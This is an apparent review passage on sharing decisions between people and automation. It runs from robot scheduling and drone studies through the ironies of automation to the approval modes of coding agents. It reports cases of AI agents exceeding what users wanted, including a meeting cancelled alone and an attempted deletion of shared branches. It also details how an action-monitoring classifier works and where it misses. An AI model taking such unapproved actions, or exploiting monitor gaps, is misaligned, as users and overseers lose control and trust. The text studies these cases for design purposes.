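Gombolay and colleagues had expected people to like sharing best, because they could pick jobs that suited them and leave the hard part of the planning to the robot. Some did value this, including one participant who wanted to choose because some jobs were "more fun", even if the work took slightly longer. But the jobs were similar, so most people had little to gain from choosing, and choosing still took them about two minutes.

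Their choices also limited how the robot could arrange the rest of the schedule. In Gombolay and colleagues' extended 2015 paper, which has the same title, participants who chose their own jobs took on about 12 percent more work than the robot would have given them. The researchers link this to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long your own work will take.

Gombolay and colleagues conclude that people care more about being on an efficient team than about having a say in the schedule. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because giving the robot authority both made the team faster and spared the participant a tedious job. One participant called planning for three workers "a headache". Researchers could separate these effects by comparing a robot that plans well with one that plans no better than the participants.

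The 2015 paper adds a second experiment, in which a person replaced the robot as co-leader. The person worked at the robot's slow pace and pretended to plan on paper, while an experimenter secretly ran the same scheduling program. Participants felt that the human co-leader liked, understood and respected them more than the robot did. But a co-leader's authority affected ratings of the robot more than ratings of the human. Gombolay and colleagues therefore suggest that robots could gain standing on a team by taking on more of the coordination. The human's ratings may have varied less simply because they were higher and had less room to improve.

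The researchers recommend giving robots as much autonomy as possible in coordinating a team. Their evidence is limited for such a strong recommendation, as they partly acknowledge, because it comes from a 90-minute session with students and young professionals whose jobs were not at risk. A factory worker who does the same jobs for years may care a great deal about which ones they get. One participant found it "soul-sucking" to take the thinking away from workers, and another warned that resentment could cancel out any time saved.

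The robot also had all the information it needed, including how long each person took over each job, and everyone agreed that the goal was to finish quickly. A hospital roster has to allow for a nurse's bad back, a feud between colleagues and a promise about Christmas, and the scheduling program may have no information about any of them. Gombolay and colleagues themselves cite a study of aircraft carrier decks in which veteran planners outperformed optimisation programs. People's willingness to let a robot assign Lego kits is therefore weak evidence about work where they have information the machine lacks, or have to live with the result.

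Several participants suggested another way to share decisions, in which the robot assigns the jobs and people can override it if they are bored or overwhelmed. Neither experiment tested this arrangement, which would save most of the planning time while letting people correct the assignments they cared about.

### Drones that suggest, ask or act

The robot's schedules contained few mistakes for people to catch. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) studied a task where human checking was more useful. In a simulator, 41 people each worked with four drones that searched for soldiers along several routes. Someone had to label each soldier as friendly, enemy or neutral, and the participant then chose a route without enemies for a supply convoy. On each five-minute mission, the drones missed two soldiers and, whenever they did the labelling, got two labels wrong.

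Each participant flew one mission under each of four arrangements. With "manual", the drones found soldiers and the participant labelled them. With "advice", the drones suggested a label, which the participant had to select. With "consent", the label was already selected and the participant confirmed or changed it. With "veto", the drones filed the label themselves and the participant could correct it afterwards. Despite its name, this last arrangement is level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the drones acted first and informed the participant later.

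| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| People who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

People performed significantly better, with less stress and a lower workload, under consent and veto than under manual and advice. However, the improvement came between advice and consent, where the drones' authority did not change, since in both nothing counted until the participant approved it. Consent differed from advice in that an answer was preselected, which saved some effort, and the message was worded differently. A drone "thinks" a soldier is an enemy under advice but has "marked" the soldier as one under consent.

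The drones gained real authority only in the step from consent to veto, which made no significant difference to accuracy, stress or workload. Rebensky and colleagues still call consent the "sweet spot", because people corrected more wrong labels, found more of the missed soldiers and chose fewer wrong routes than under veto. These differences are what one would expect if people check less once the machine has acted, but they are based on only two wrong labels per mission and a few wrong routes.

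Trust did not differ significantly between the four arrangements. That result is hard to interpret because the researchers had excluded six people with extreme scores for trust or for taking their own backup pictures, which the researchers treated as a sign of distrust.

### Asking only when something may be wrong

A newer experiment suggests that people can feel more in control when a system asks them less often. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave 450 people an agent that wrote messages for them in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. In some versions, the agent could access personal facts the participant wanted to keep from the others.

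Some participants had to approve or edit every message, and others could only watch as the agent sent them. For a third group, the agent sent most messages itself but asked for approval when a separate program detected something potentially sensitive. This third group trusted the agent more and worried less about privacy than those who approved everything. They also felt more in control and were better at noticing when a message gave away private information. Participants who could only watch had about the same trust and privacy concern as those who approved every message.

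People may pay more attention to requests when they are rare, which also matters for software that asks its user to approve every command. But the benefit depends on the detector, because when it misses a private fact, the agent sends the message without asking anyone. The participants also used the agent for only a few minutes, so they had little time to tire of approving messages or to learn how often the detector failed.

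### Who moves the setting

Zhang and colleagues' selective agent is an example of *adaptive automation*, in which the system itself changes how much it does. The trigger may be an event, a fixed time, a drop in the person's performance or a physiological sign of stress. In *adaptable automation*, the person makes the change, for instance by pressing a button to take over the steering.

The National Academies committee gives an example of the adaptive kind, a system in some US fighter aircraft that takes control from the pilot when the plane is about to hit the ground. The system has saved several lives, although it may make pilots complacent. An adaptable version would be useless to a pilot who had lost consciousness or had not noticed the ground approaching.

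When people do have time to choose, they seem to do better if the choice is theirs. In a 2021 review that the committee cites, Gloria Calhoun found that studies comparing the two approaches generally favoured adaptable automation for workload, performance and people's preferences, though she cautioned that there were few such studies. One likely reason is that a person who makes the change can prepare for it, while an automatic change may surprise them.

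The drawback is that managing the setting adds work. The committee cites experiments in which operators became too busy to change the level of automation, so they could not get help when they most needed it. The students in the drone-planning task also reported a higher workload when they had to choose a display, even though that choice was all they had to manage.

Adaptive systems can also add work at the wrong moment. In *Adaptive automation*, a 2018 driving experiment, some drivers steered until they were distracted, and the car then took over. Others let the car steer until they were distracted, and then had to take control back when they were already busy. The first group reported the lowest workload. The automated steering never failed, so drivers could safely ignore it, which would not be true of most real systems.

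A designer can combine the two approaches, as Christopher Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005. For example, a pilot might set the normal level of automation before a flight, but the aircraft could still intervene in an emergency.

### A rule for handing over a decision

An adaptive system needs a rule for when to involve a person. Suppose that an agent makes the wrong choice in 10 percent of cases and a person in 3 percent. A wrong choice costs 100, and interrupting the person costs 5. The average costs are:

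Act alone: 0.10 × 100 = 10

Ask: 0.03 × 100 + 5 = 8

The agent should ask. If an interruption costs 8 instead of 5, asking costs 11 and the agent should act. In general, it should ask when

(agent's error rate − person's error rate) × cost of an error > cost of asking

Here the left side is 7, so asking is worthwhile as long as an interruption costs less than that.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes earlier systems with simpler rules. Some handed a decision to a person whenever the agent was uncertain, which can mean asking about things that hardly matter. Others did so whenever a mistake could do serious harm, even if the person was no more likely to be right.

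An agent can do much better if it can identify the cases that are hard for it. Suppose its 10 percent error rate is an average of 2 percent on easy cases and 18 percent on hard ones, with equal numbers of each, and the person errs in 3 percent of both. Acting alone on the easy cases gives a loss of 2 and asking about the hard ones gives a loss of 8, for an average of 5. Always asking would give 8, and always acting alone would give 10.

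The rule also assumes that people think about the question before they answer. Someone who approves whatever the agent proposes has the same 10 percent error rate as the agent, so asking them costs 15 and prevents no errors. The recruiters with the more accurate assistant partly did this, rejecting only about half of its wrong recommendations.

Current language models can make this kind of comparison when it is simple enough. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had four models play a maze game in which a model and a person each controlled a figure, and the team won when either figure reached the target. On each turn, the model moved its own figure or gave the move to the person. Three of the models could solve nearly every maze alone. They gave the person the first move about 80 percent of the time when the person's route was two steps shorter, and almost never otherwise.

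The fourth model solved only 22 percent of the mazes alone and gave the person most of the moves regardless of who was closer. Counting requests for help would make it look like the most cooperative of the four. The evidence is limited because the only human players were four of the paper's authors, and because the models could work out from the map who was better placed, which an agent at work usually has to guess.

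### Delay and actions that nobody can undo

People do not always answer, which may keep the rest of the team waiting. Scerri and colleagues learned this from Electric Elves, a system that ran their research group's meetings for more than six months. Each researcher had a software agent that could reschedule meetings, order lunch, or volunteer its user to give a talk.

In the first version, the agents learned from examples when to ask. An agent that had asked its user about a meeting would wait indefinitely for an answer while the other researchers sat in the meeting room. The developers then added a five-minute limit, after which the agent decided alone. One agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting when its user didn't answer in time. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because each delay looked reasonable by itself.

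Scerri and colleagues replaced this single handover with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of steps. For example, H(5)A means that if the human hasn't decided within five minutes, the agent decides. A strategy can also include a step that allows more time, such as postponing the meeting once by 15 minutes. The agent estimates how good each party's decision would be, how likely the person is to reply by a given time, and how much the delay would harm the team, then picks the sequence with the best expected result.

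The earlier example shows how this works. Keep the error rates and the interruption cost of 5, and let each minute of waiting cost 0.5. Nine times in ten the person replies after one minute, and otherwise after an hour. If the agent waits two minutes and then decides alone, the average cost is

5 + 0.9 × (3 + 0.5) + 0.1 × (10 + 1) = 9.25

The next table compares this strategy with others. In its last column, the penalty for an error rises to 1,000, as might happen if nobody can undo the action. In the bottom row, the agent takes a penalty of 1 to postpone the deadline, after which waiting carries no penalty.

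| Strategy | Error costs 100 | Error costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 10.00 | 100.00 |
| Ask and wait for a reply | 11.45 | 38.45 |
| Ask, wait two minutes, then act | 9.25 | 42.55 |
| Ask, wait two minutes, postpone, then wait | 8.65 | 35.65 |

A time limit is better than open-ended waiting when mistakes do little harm, but worse when they do serious harm, so silence should not count as consent to an irreversible action. Postponing works best in both cases because it is a small step that protects the team from delay without settling the question. It would lose this advantage if the agent had to do it repeatedly, as with the meeting that was moved almost 50 times.

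Mirsky and colleagues argue that developers of today's agents should take up this older research. They add that an action may already be under way when the person replies. If an agent has sent half of a set of cancellations, stopping could leave the group more confused than finishing would. The agent then has to weigh the drawbacks of stopping against those of finishing. Asking for approval before sending the first message would have avoided the problem.

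The estimates behind such a rule can be badly wrong, especially for rare and serious mistakes. After using Electric Elves, some researchers wanted guarantees as well as good average results. Scerri and colleagues let them set constraints that forbade an agent from taking particular actions or required it to hand over particular decisions. The agent still adjusted its own authority from case to case, but only within limits its user had set in advance, when the user was not busy.

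## Process-control simulations: what happens when a highly automated system fails

An operator who has watched a machine work for hours may have stopped checking it or be out of practice at the job, yet rules for handing a decision to a person usually treat the person's error rate as fixed. Researchers study this problem in simulated plants, where automation runs a process and a person deals with the faults. The automation can fail by stopping, which leaves the person to do its work by hand, or by continuing to run while giving wrong advice.

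### A life-support system with three aids

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to look after the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. The system kept the oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. A warning light then came on, and the student had to find the cause, order the right repair, and control the damaged part of the system by hand during the one-minute repair. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

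A quarter of the students worked without help, and the others had one of three aids:

- The *diagnosing aid* named the fault.
- The *planning aid* named the fault and listed the actions to take.
- The *acting aid* did both, and carried out the actions once the student had confirmed the diagnosis and the plan.

All three aids gave the same diagnoses. Students could check most of them by opening two to four readings on the screen. For the most complex faults, they also had to adjust the system to rule out another possible cause. The researchers warned students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

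The experiment had five 40-minute blocks, with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks and could use the aids in the middle three. The aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly, but misdiagnosed an extra fault at the end of the fourth block.

| | No aid | Diagnosing aid | Planning aid | Acting aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults diagnosed correctly at the first attempt, blocks 2 to 4 | 91% | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
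| Time until the correct repair order | – | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Time with oxygen out of range | – | 143 s | 138 s | 103 s |
| Students who got the extra fault wrong | 1 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Control by hand, last block compared with first | Better | Better | Better | Slightly worse |

While the aids were right, students did better with more automation. Those with the acting aid kept the oxygen in range for longer, remembered more of their carbon dioxide entries and reported the largest drop in workload. They also ordered repairs about eight seconds sooner than the other two groups. Their aid's diagnoses were no better, so they evidently accepted them more quickly. On the most complex faults, they opened the necessary readings but tended to skip the adjustments that would have ruled out another cause.

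The acting aid's approval step may have encouraged this, because the sooner a student confirmed, the sooner the aid dealt with the problem. In 2002, Bernd Lorenz and colleagues had used a similar task with an aid that waited for a fixed time and then acted unless the student vetoed it. Students gained nothing by confirming quickly, and they spent longer cross-checking than students who had to carry out the actions themselves. They also coped better by hand when the automation failed completely. Time pressure differed between the groups, so the veto may not have been the cause, but a designer could easily test a fixed waiting period.

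### Losing practice and missing errors

Without the aids in the last block, students in all three groups diagnosed faults at least as well as before, but they differed in how well they controlled the system by hand. Students with the diagnosing or planning aid had controlled it by hand throughout and had improved, while those with the acting aid had not done so for two hours and were slightly worse than at the start.

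Manzey and colleagues call the evidence for this difference weak. The difference became statistically significant when they combined the diagnosing and planning groups and compared them with the acting group. It also reflects missed practice as much as lost skill, because the other groups had two more hours to learn. Over months or years, operators might lose far more of their skill than a laboratory session can show.

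When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, between 36 and 50 percent of the students in each aided group accepted it, and the small differences between the groups were not significant. Leaving the planning and actions to the students therefore preserved their practice at manual control but did not visibly protect them against a wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. A wrong aid can leave people worse off than no aid, as *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) also found with an air traffic control task.

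Other experiments have found that wrong advice harms performance more when the aid makes more of the decision. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots either an aid that identified whether ice was building up on the wing or the tailplane, or one that also recommended a response. Both reduced performance when they were wrong, and the second reduced it more. All three life-support aids supplied a specific diagnosis, which may be why adding a plan or an action made no difference.

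Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, only seven had skipped the checks. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error slowed down when they reached the contradictory readings, whereas those who missed it spent no longer on them than usual. They seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in.

Manzey and colleagues tested this explanation in a second experiment, with 88 students who all used the acting aid. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as the student had accepted or rejected it, and asked what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted it, and six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had opened them, but four of these could not report correctly what they had seen. The nitrogen flow had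 been much too low, but three remembered it as normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

The numbers are small, but they matter for how designers measure oversight. If designers only logged which screens an operator opened, all five of those students would appear careful. Measuring how long operators spend on a reading, or asking them about its value, would be a better test.

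### More automation in 18 experiments

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different *degrees of automation*. They defined a system as having a higher degree of automation if it does more within one of the four stages of a task (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out), or if it also takes on later stages. This definition can't rank some pairs of systems, such as one that does nearly all of the analysis and one that does a little of both the analysis and the action. However, none of the 18 experiments compared systems like these.

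Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the researchers ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, treating results that did not differ significantly as ties. They then calculated Kendall's τ, which compares the two rankings pair by pair. τ is +1 if more automation always goes with a higher result and −1 if it always goes with a lower one.

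The three life-support aids make three pairs. On control by hand after the aid had gone, the acting aid did worse than each of the others, which gives two pairs where more automation goes with a worse result. The diagnosing and planning aids tied. The formula corrects for the tie by using the number of pairs that differ in automation (three) and in result (two):

τ = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) ≈ −0.82

Averaged over the experiments that measured each outcome, the values were as follows:

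| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally improved performance in routine conditions and worsened it after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues call this trade-off the *lumberjack effect*, because a taller tree falls harder. The routine benefit is well supported. The result for performance after a failure is statistically significant but comes from only nine experiments, five of which found worse performance with more automation. The evidence on workload is weaker still. Two experiments found that more automation increased workload, but the published p-value of 0.056 doesn't match the published test statistic, which gives a p-value of about 0.11.

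The figure for situation awareness covers several kinds of evidence. In some experiments, researchers asked people about the state of the system. In others, they counted mistakes, such as following wrong advice, as signs that people had lost track of what was happening.

Onnasch and colleagues also looked for the point at which more automation makes performance after a failure worse, and placed it between analysing information and selecting an action. In six experiments with systems on both sides of that boundary, the average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after failure. Their explanation is that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation, which helps them when they have to take over.

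The τ of −0.90 makes the location of the boundary look more certain than it is. Judging by the values given for each experiment, only two of the six contributed to that value, and both came from Manzey's laboratory. In the life-support experiment, performance dropped one stage later than that boundary, when the aid began to carry out the actions. The other experiment compared only the diagnosing and acting aids, so it can't show whether the drop began with planning or acting. τ can't locate the drop either, because it would still have been −0.82 if the planning aid had done as badly as the acting aid.

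Designers can still conclude from these experiments that operators need regular practice, on the job or elsewhere, at any task they will have to do by hand when the automation fails. Approving the machine's actions doesn't give them that practice.

### Why a more reliable system can be harder to rescue

More reliable automation fails less often, but it can also make operators less able to deal with the failures that remain. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as one of the "ironies of automation". An advanced system takes over the routine work that would have kept operators in practice and leaves them the problems it cannot solve, which tend to be the hardest. The operator may then face a high workload and a difficult problem at the same time.

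In 2017, Endsley added that more reliable automation makes operators less likely to know what is happening when they need to take over. People have little reason to check a machine that is nearly always right, as the recruiters with the more accurate assistant showed. Automation is also often meant to free people for other tasks, which they can't attend to while watching the machine closely.

Whether better reliability makes the whole system safer depends on how much worse people become at recovery. Suppose that automation fails ten times a year and operators recover from 90 percent of the failures, leaving one accident. A new version fails four times a year. The number of accidents is

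failures × share that operators do not recover from

If operators now recover from 80 percent of the failures, there are 4 × 0.20 = 0.8 accidents a year, and the new version is safer. If they recover from only 60 percent, there are 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 accidents, and it is more dangerous. The two versions are equally safe at a recovery rate of 75 percent. A manufacturer that tests only how often its automation fails can't tell which version is safer.

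The second life-support experiment gives some evidence on how an aid's good record affects the people using it. Before the final wrong diagnosis, some students had seen the aid give five correct diagnoses in a row and others had seen 20. Half of each group had also seen it make a mistake at the start.

| | Five correct diagnoses | Twenty correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake | 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis | 3 of 22 |
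| A mistake at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Students were more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis if they had never seen the aid fail. Overall, 20 percent of them did, compared with under 5 percent of students who had seen a failure. A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students more likely to accept the wrong one. High reliability might therefore cause some of its harm by keeping people from seeing what a failure looks like. However, two hours is too short to rule out a slower effect of a long good record.

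Trust fell sharply after the early mistake and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but checking stayed high even as trust returned. Students who had seen the mistake opened 97 percent of the necessary readings over the session, compared with 92 percent for the others. Manzey and colleagues suggest including failures in training, which would let operators learn from them safely without making the real system less reliable to keep people alert.

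### A clear display and an inattentive operator

Slides hosted by NASA propose transparency as a remedy for the trade-off, on the grounds that operators who can see what the automation is doing will be more aware of the situation when it fails. The National Academies committee points out that a clearer display can help only once the operator is paying attention to it, and operators of highly automated systems usually attend to something else. People are especially likely to miss an event that is rare, unexpected, hard to notice and away from the centre of their view. The committee therefore wants better ways to detect situations that an AI system was not trained to handle, and to help people understand them quickly.

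In the life-support experiments, some students looked straight at a clear nitrogen reading without noticing that it was wrong, so opening the right display may not be enough either. These students might also have missed a further explanation on the same screen.

A design that interrupts the operator might work better. In the life-support system, a separate program could compare the actual nitrogen flow with the flow implied by the aid's diagnosis, and alert the operator if the two differed. Alerts would have to be rare and usually correct, or operators would learn to ignore them. The program would also have to work independently of the aid, since a program with the same flaw would miss the same errors.

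The committee bases its advice on decision authority on the same concern. It expects the fewest such problems from AI that helps people understand a situation, and the most from AI that performs a whole function, from gathering data to acting. Systems in between keep people somewhat better informed than full automation does, but usually not well enough to overcome the problem. Where events move too fast for human decisions, as in some cyber defence, the committee accepts that the system may have to act by itself.

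### Licensed crews and a valve that stayed open

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that the trade-off applies to professionals doing realistic work. They had already spent years on plant-simulator research, and *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) presents their loss of faith in levels of automation through four studies. They then tested the trade-off directly in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019).

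Licensed crews tested the pressure relief system of a nuclear power plant in a full-scope simulator, both manually and with a computerised procedure system at three degrees of automation. During the test, a valve failed to close. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the failure or change their workload. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts.

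Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the valve had failed while the automated procedure system kept working, so the system could reasonably have helped the crews deal with the valve. A test of the trade-off would need the procedure system to stop or to recommend a wrong step. The study also had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after the failure.

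They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, in which operators judged how important various readings were. Those judgments depend partly on general knowledge of the plant. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Only eight crews took part, and their own ratings of how far automation had left them out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern.

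In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their conclusion that evidence for the trade-off in complex work is lacking. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argue that researchers have defined automation failure too narrowly, and use three aviation safety events to show what the definition leaves out. An operator cares whether the process is under control, regardless of where the fault began.

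That is a good reason to study many kinds of failure, but the valve experiment still doesn't test the trade-off. In the life-support simulation, faulty valves were part of the routine condition, because the aid was there to deal with them. More automation helped in that condition too, so the plant and life-support results are compatible. The plant result shows that automation need not hurt professionals' performance when something else breaks and the automation still works, but it doesn't show what happens when they lose the automation or get a wrong answer from it.

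The study found no difference in how crews handled the failure, but with only eight crews it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Each crew also worked under every condition, so the later valve failures may not have surprised anyone, and the trade-off concerns unexpected failures. The crews' ratings are weak evidence in the other direction, since operators may have reported their general beliefs about automation.

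Neither side has yet shown how large the trade-off is in a working plant. Wickens and colleagues concede that their 2014 analysis included few professionals in realistic settings, and they say it is an open question whether its findings apply to such work. Aviation accident reports often mention pilots who had lost track of what was happening, but the reports leave out flights on which automation prevented an accident. A plant operator could get more direct evidence during its crews' normal simulator training by switching off the automation or making it give a wrong instruction.

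### Do levels of automation help designers?

This disagreement follows from an older one about whether a scale of automation is a sensible way to describe shared work. The National Academies committee summarises both sides. Critics including Jeffrey Bradshaw, Sidney Dekker and David Woods have argued that the levels have little scientific basis or practical use. In their view, the levels divide tasks between people and machines in a fixed way, as if one could replace the other without changing the rest of the work.

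David Kaber and Endsley reply that the levels give a precise meaning to vague terms such as "semi-autonomous" and let researchers predict how a design will affect workload, awareness and performance. A system can also move between levels. Anyone who builds an automated system has to decide what it will do and what the person will do, whether or not they use a scale to describe the choice.

Kaber himself had raised concerns about how useful the levels are in design. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying the model of the trade-off in some respects and elaborating it in others can meet some of these concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning have a more basic objection. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can predict from laboratory results. They would rather study complex work directly and draw design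 principles from what they find.

The four stages describe well how the three aids in the life-support experiment differed, and they helped to explain who would lose practice at manual control. But the critics are right that a machine does not simply replace a person in one part of the work. The aid that took action gave the same diagnoses as the others, yet students checked its most complex diagnoses less thoroughly, so automating the last stage changed how people did an earlier one.

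The stages are therefore most useful as a list of questions about a design, such as which skills people will stop practising and what they will need to know if they take over. Answering those questions requires a test, because a design's position on the scale isn't enough. The position also doesn't show how long the machine stays in control.

### A system that takes control for a few seconds

How long an automated system holds control can make a big difference. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, for example, takes control of a fighter aircraft only when a crash is imminent, and the pilot keeps control for the rest of the flight.

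The timing of the takeover matters. Suppose that a jet is 1,500 metres above the ground and descending at 200 metres per second, and that it needs 900 metres to pull out. The time left before a crash becomes unavoidable is

(1,500 − 900) / 200 = 3 seconds

A system that steps in one second before that point gives the pilot two seconds to act first. Stepping in earlier would leave more room for error but would also interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose and about to pull up. Asking for approval would use up the time the system has left to save the aircraft.

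Limiting authority in this way avoids much of what went wrong with the acting aid. Pilots still do the flying, so they keep practicing and don't have to supervise the system for hours. Endsley counts longer periods of automatic control as "more automation", along with higher levels and more functions. When Kaber and Endsley varied level and duration together in 2004, level mainly affected situation awareness, while the share of time under automatic control mainly affected workload. The collision avoidance system uses a very high level of automation, but only for a very short time.

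The pilot can still come to depend on the system. The National Academies committee bases its concern about complacency on 2017 research by Lyons and colleagues, and presents it as a risk, not a measured rise in dangerous flying. A complacent pilot might fly lower than before or watch the altitude less carefully, and trust ratings would not show this. The Air Force could check whether the system steps in more often per thousand hours of comparable flying as pilots get used to it.

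Some complacency would not cancel the benefit. If the system prevented 90 percent of the crashes it was built to prevent, pilots would have to be on course to hit the ground ten times as often to crash as often as they would without it. But this calculation leaves out hazards the system cannot detect. A pilot who pays less attention because of the system may also be slower to notice another aircraft, and the system would not prevent that collision.

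## Coding agents: choosing which actions need a person's approval

A fighter jet's collision avoidance system has authority over a single manoeuvre, but a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software, can do almost anything its user could do by typing commands. The agent's designers must decide which actions need a person's approval, and users can usually change that decision. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, is a useful case because Anthropic has published data on how much authority users give it and how carefully they approve its actions. In August 2026, the company used some of that data to justify asking users for approval far less often.

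### From one request to dozens of actions

Claude Code combines a language model with tools for searching and editing files, running commands and using the web. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that the model gathers information, acts, checks the result, and repeats these steps until it has finished. If a user asks it to fix failing tests, it might run the tests, read the error messages, find and change the relevant code, and run the tests again. A single request can lead to dozens of actions. The user can press a key to stop the agent at any point, or type a correction while it works.

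Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can easily undo a mistake by restoring the old version. But saved copies don't help if the agent deletes records from a company's database or publishes private code, because those actions affect other computers.

### Six permission modes

A *permission mode* sets what the agent may do without asking. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six:

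| Mode | What the agent may do without asking | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Read files | Sensitive work |
| Accept edits | Also edit files and run common file commands, such as moving and copying | Code the user will review afterwards |
| Plan | Read files and explore, but not edit code until the user approves a plan | Deciding on an approach |
| Auto | Anything that an automated check does not block | Long tasks |
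| Don't ask | Only what the user has approved in advance | Unattended scripts |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Isolated machines |

Claude Code's "don't ask" and "bypass permissions" modes normally don't interrupt the user. However, "don't ask" refuses any action that would otherwise need approval, while "bypass permissions" carries out nearly all such actions. The number of approval requests is therefore a poor measure of an agent's authority.

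Users can adjust a mode with standing rules that allow an action, forbid it or require approval for it. For example, a team could use auto mode but require approval before the agent sends code to a shared server.

A few actions, such as deleting the user's home folder, get special treatment in every mode. If the agent tries this in auto mode, the terminal prompts the user for approval and starts a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, Anthropic's software refuses the command and the agent carries on with other work. The Electric Elves agent that cancelled a meeting instead treated the lack of a reply as consent.

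### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026. In this mode, a second language model, which the company calls the classifier, approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Claude Code deals with each action in a fixed order:

1. If one of the user's standing rules covers the action, the rule usually decides. Auto mode ignores the broadest "allow" rules, which would let the riskiest commands skip the check.
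2. The agent may read files and edit most files in its project folder without a check.
3. The classifier judges nearly everything else, including most commands and any action that affects another computer.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an agent could otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision.

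The classifier has to judge both whether an action is dangerous and whether the user agreed to it. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server. Auto mode is meant to block this, because the deletion is permanent and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

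The classifier works in two stages. A quick first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Unwanted actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
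| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer false alarms, the same trade-off as setting a higher alarm threshold. The miss rate is a rough estimate from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

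When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for approval, as it would in manual mode. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. An agent would reach the limit of 20 after about 235 harmless actions at the first stage's false-alarm rate, or about 5,000 at the combined rate. In an unattended run, nobody can approve the blocked action, so it doesn't happen and the agent keeps working.

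Users can also set limits in conversation, such as telling the agent not to publish anything until they have reviewed it. The classifier enforces these limits by rereading them from the conversation each time. In a long session, the software shortens the conversation to save space and may drop the message containing the limit. Anthropic recommends a standing "deny" rule for anything that must never happen.

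### Codex and the limits of its sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has separate settings for what it can access and who approves its requests for more access. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system normally keeps Codex inside a *sandbox*, where it can edit files in its project folder but not use the network. Inside the sandbox, Codex works without asking for approval. By default, the user reviews its requests to go outside the sandbox, but a second AI agent reviews them if the user turns on Auto-review. Full Access removes both the sandbox and the approval requests. Claude Code also offers a sandbox, which works separately from its permission modes.

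*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex. The agents carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person in the default mode, but auto-review reduced the interruptions to three. It approved 713 of the actions and rejected seven. After four of the rejections, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

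A sandbox's limits don't depend on anyone's judgement. A program without network access can't send a file anywhere, even if the person or AI reviewing its commands misreads one. But agents often have ordinary reasons to use the network, so a strict sandbox still leads to many requests for approval.

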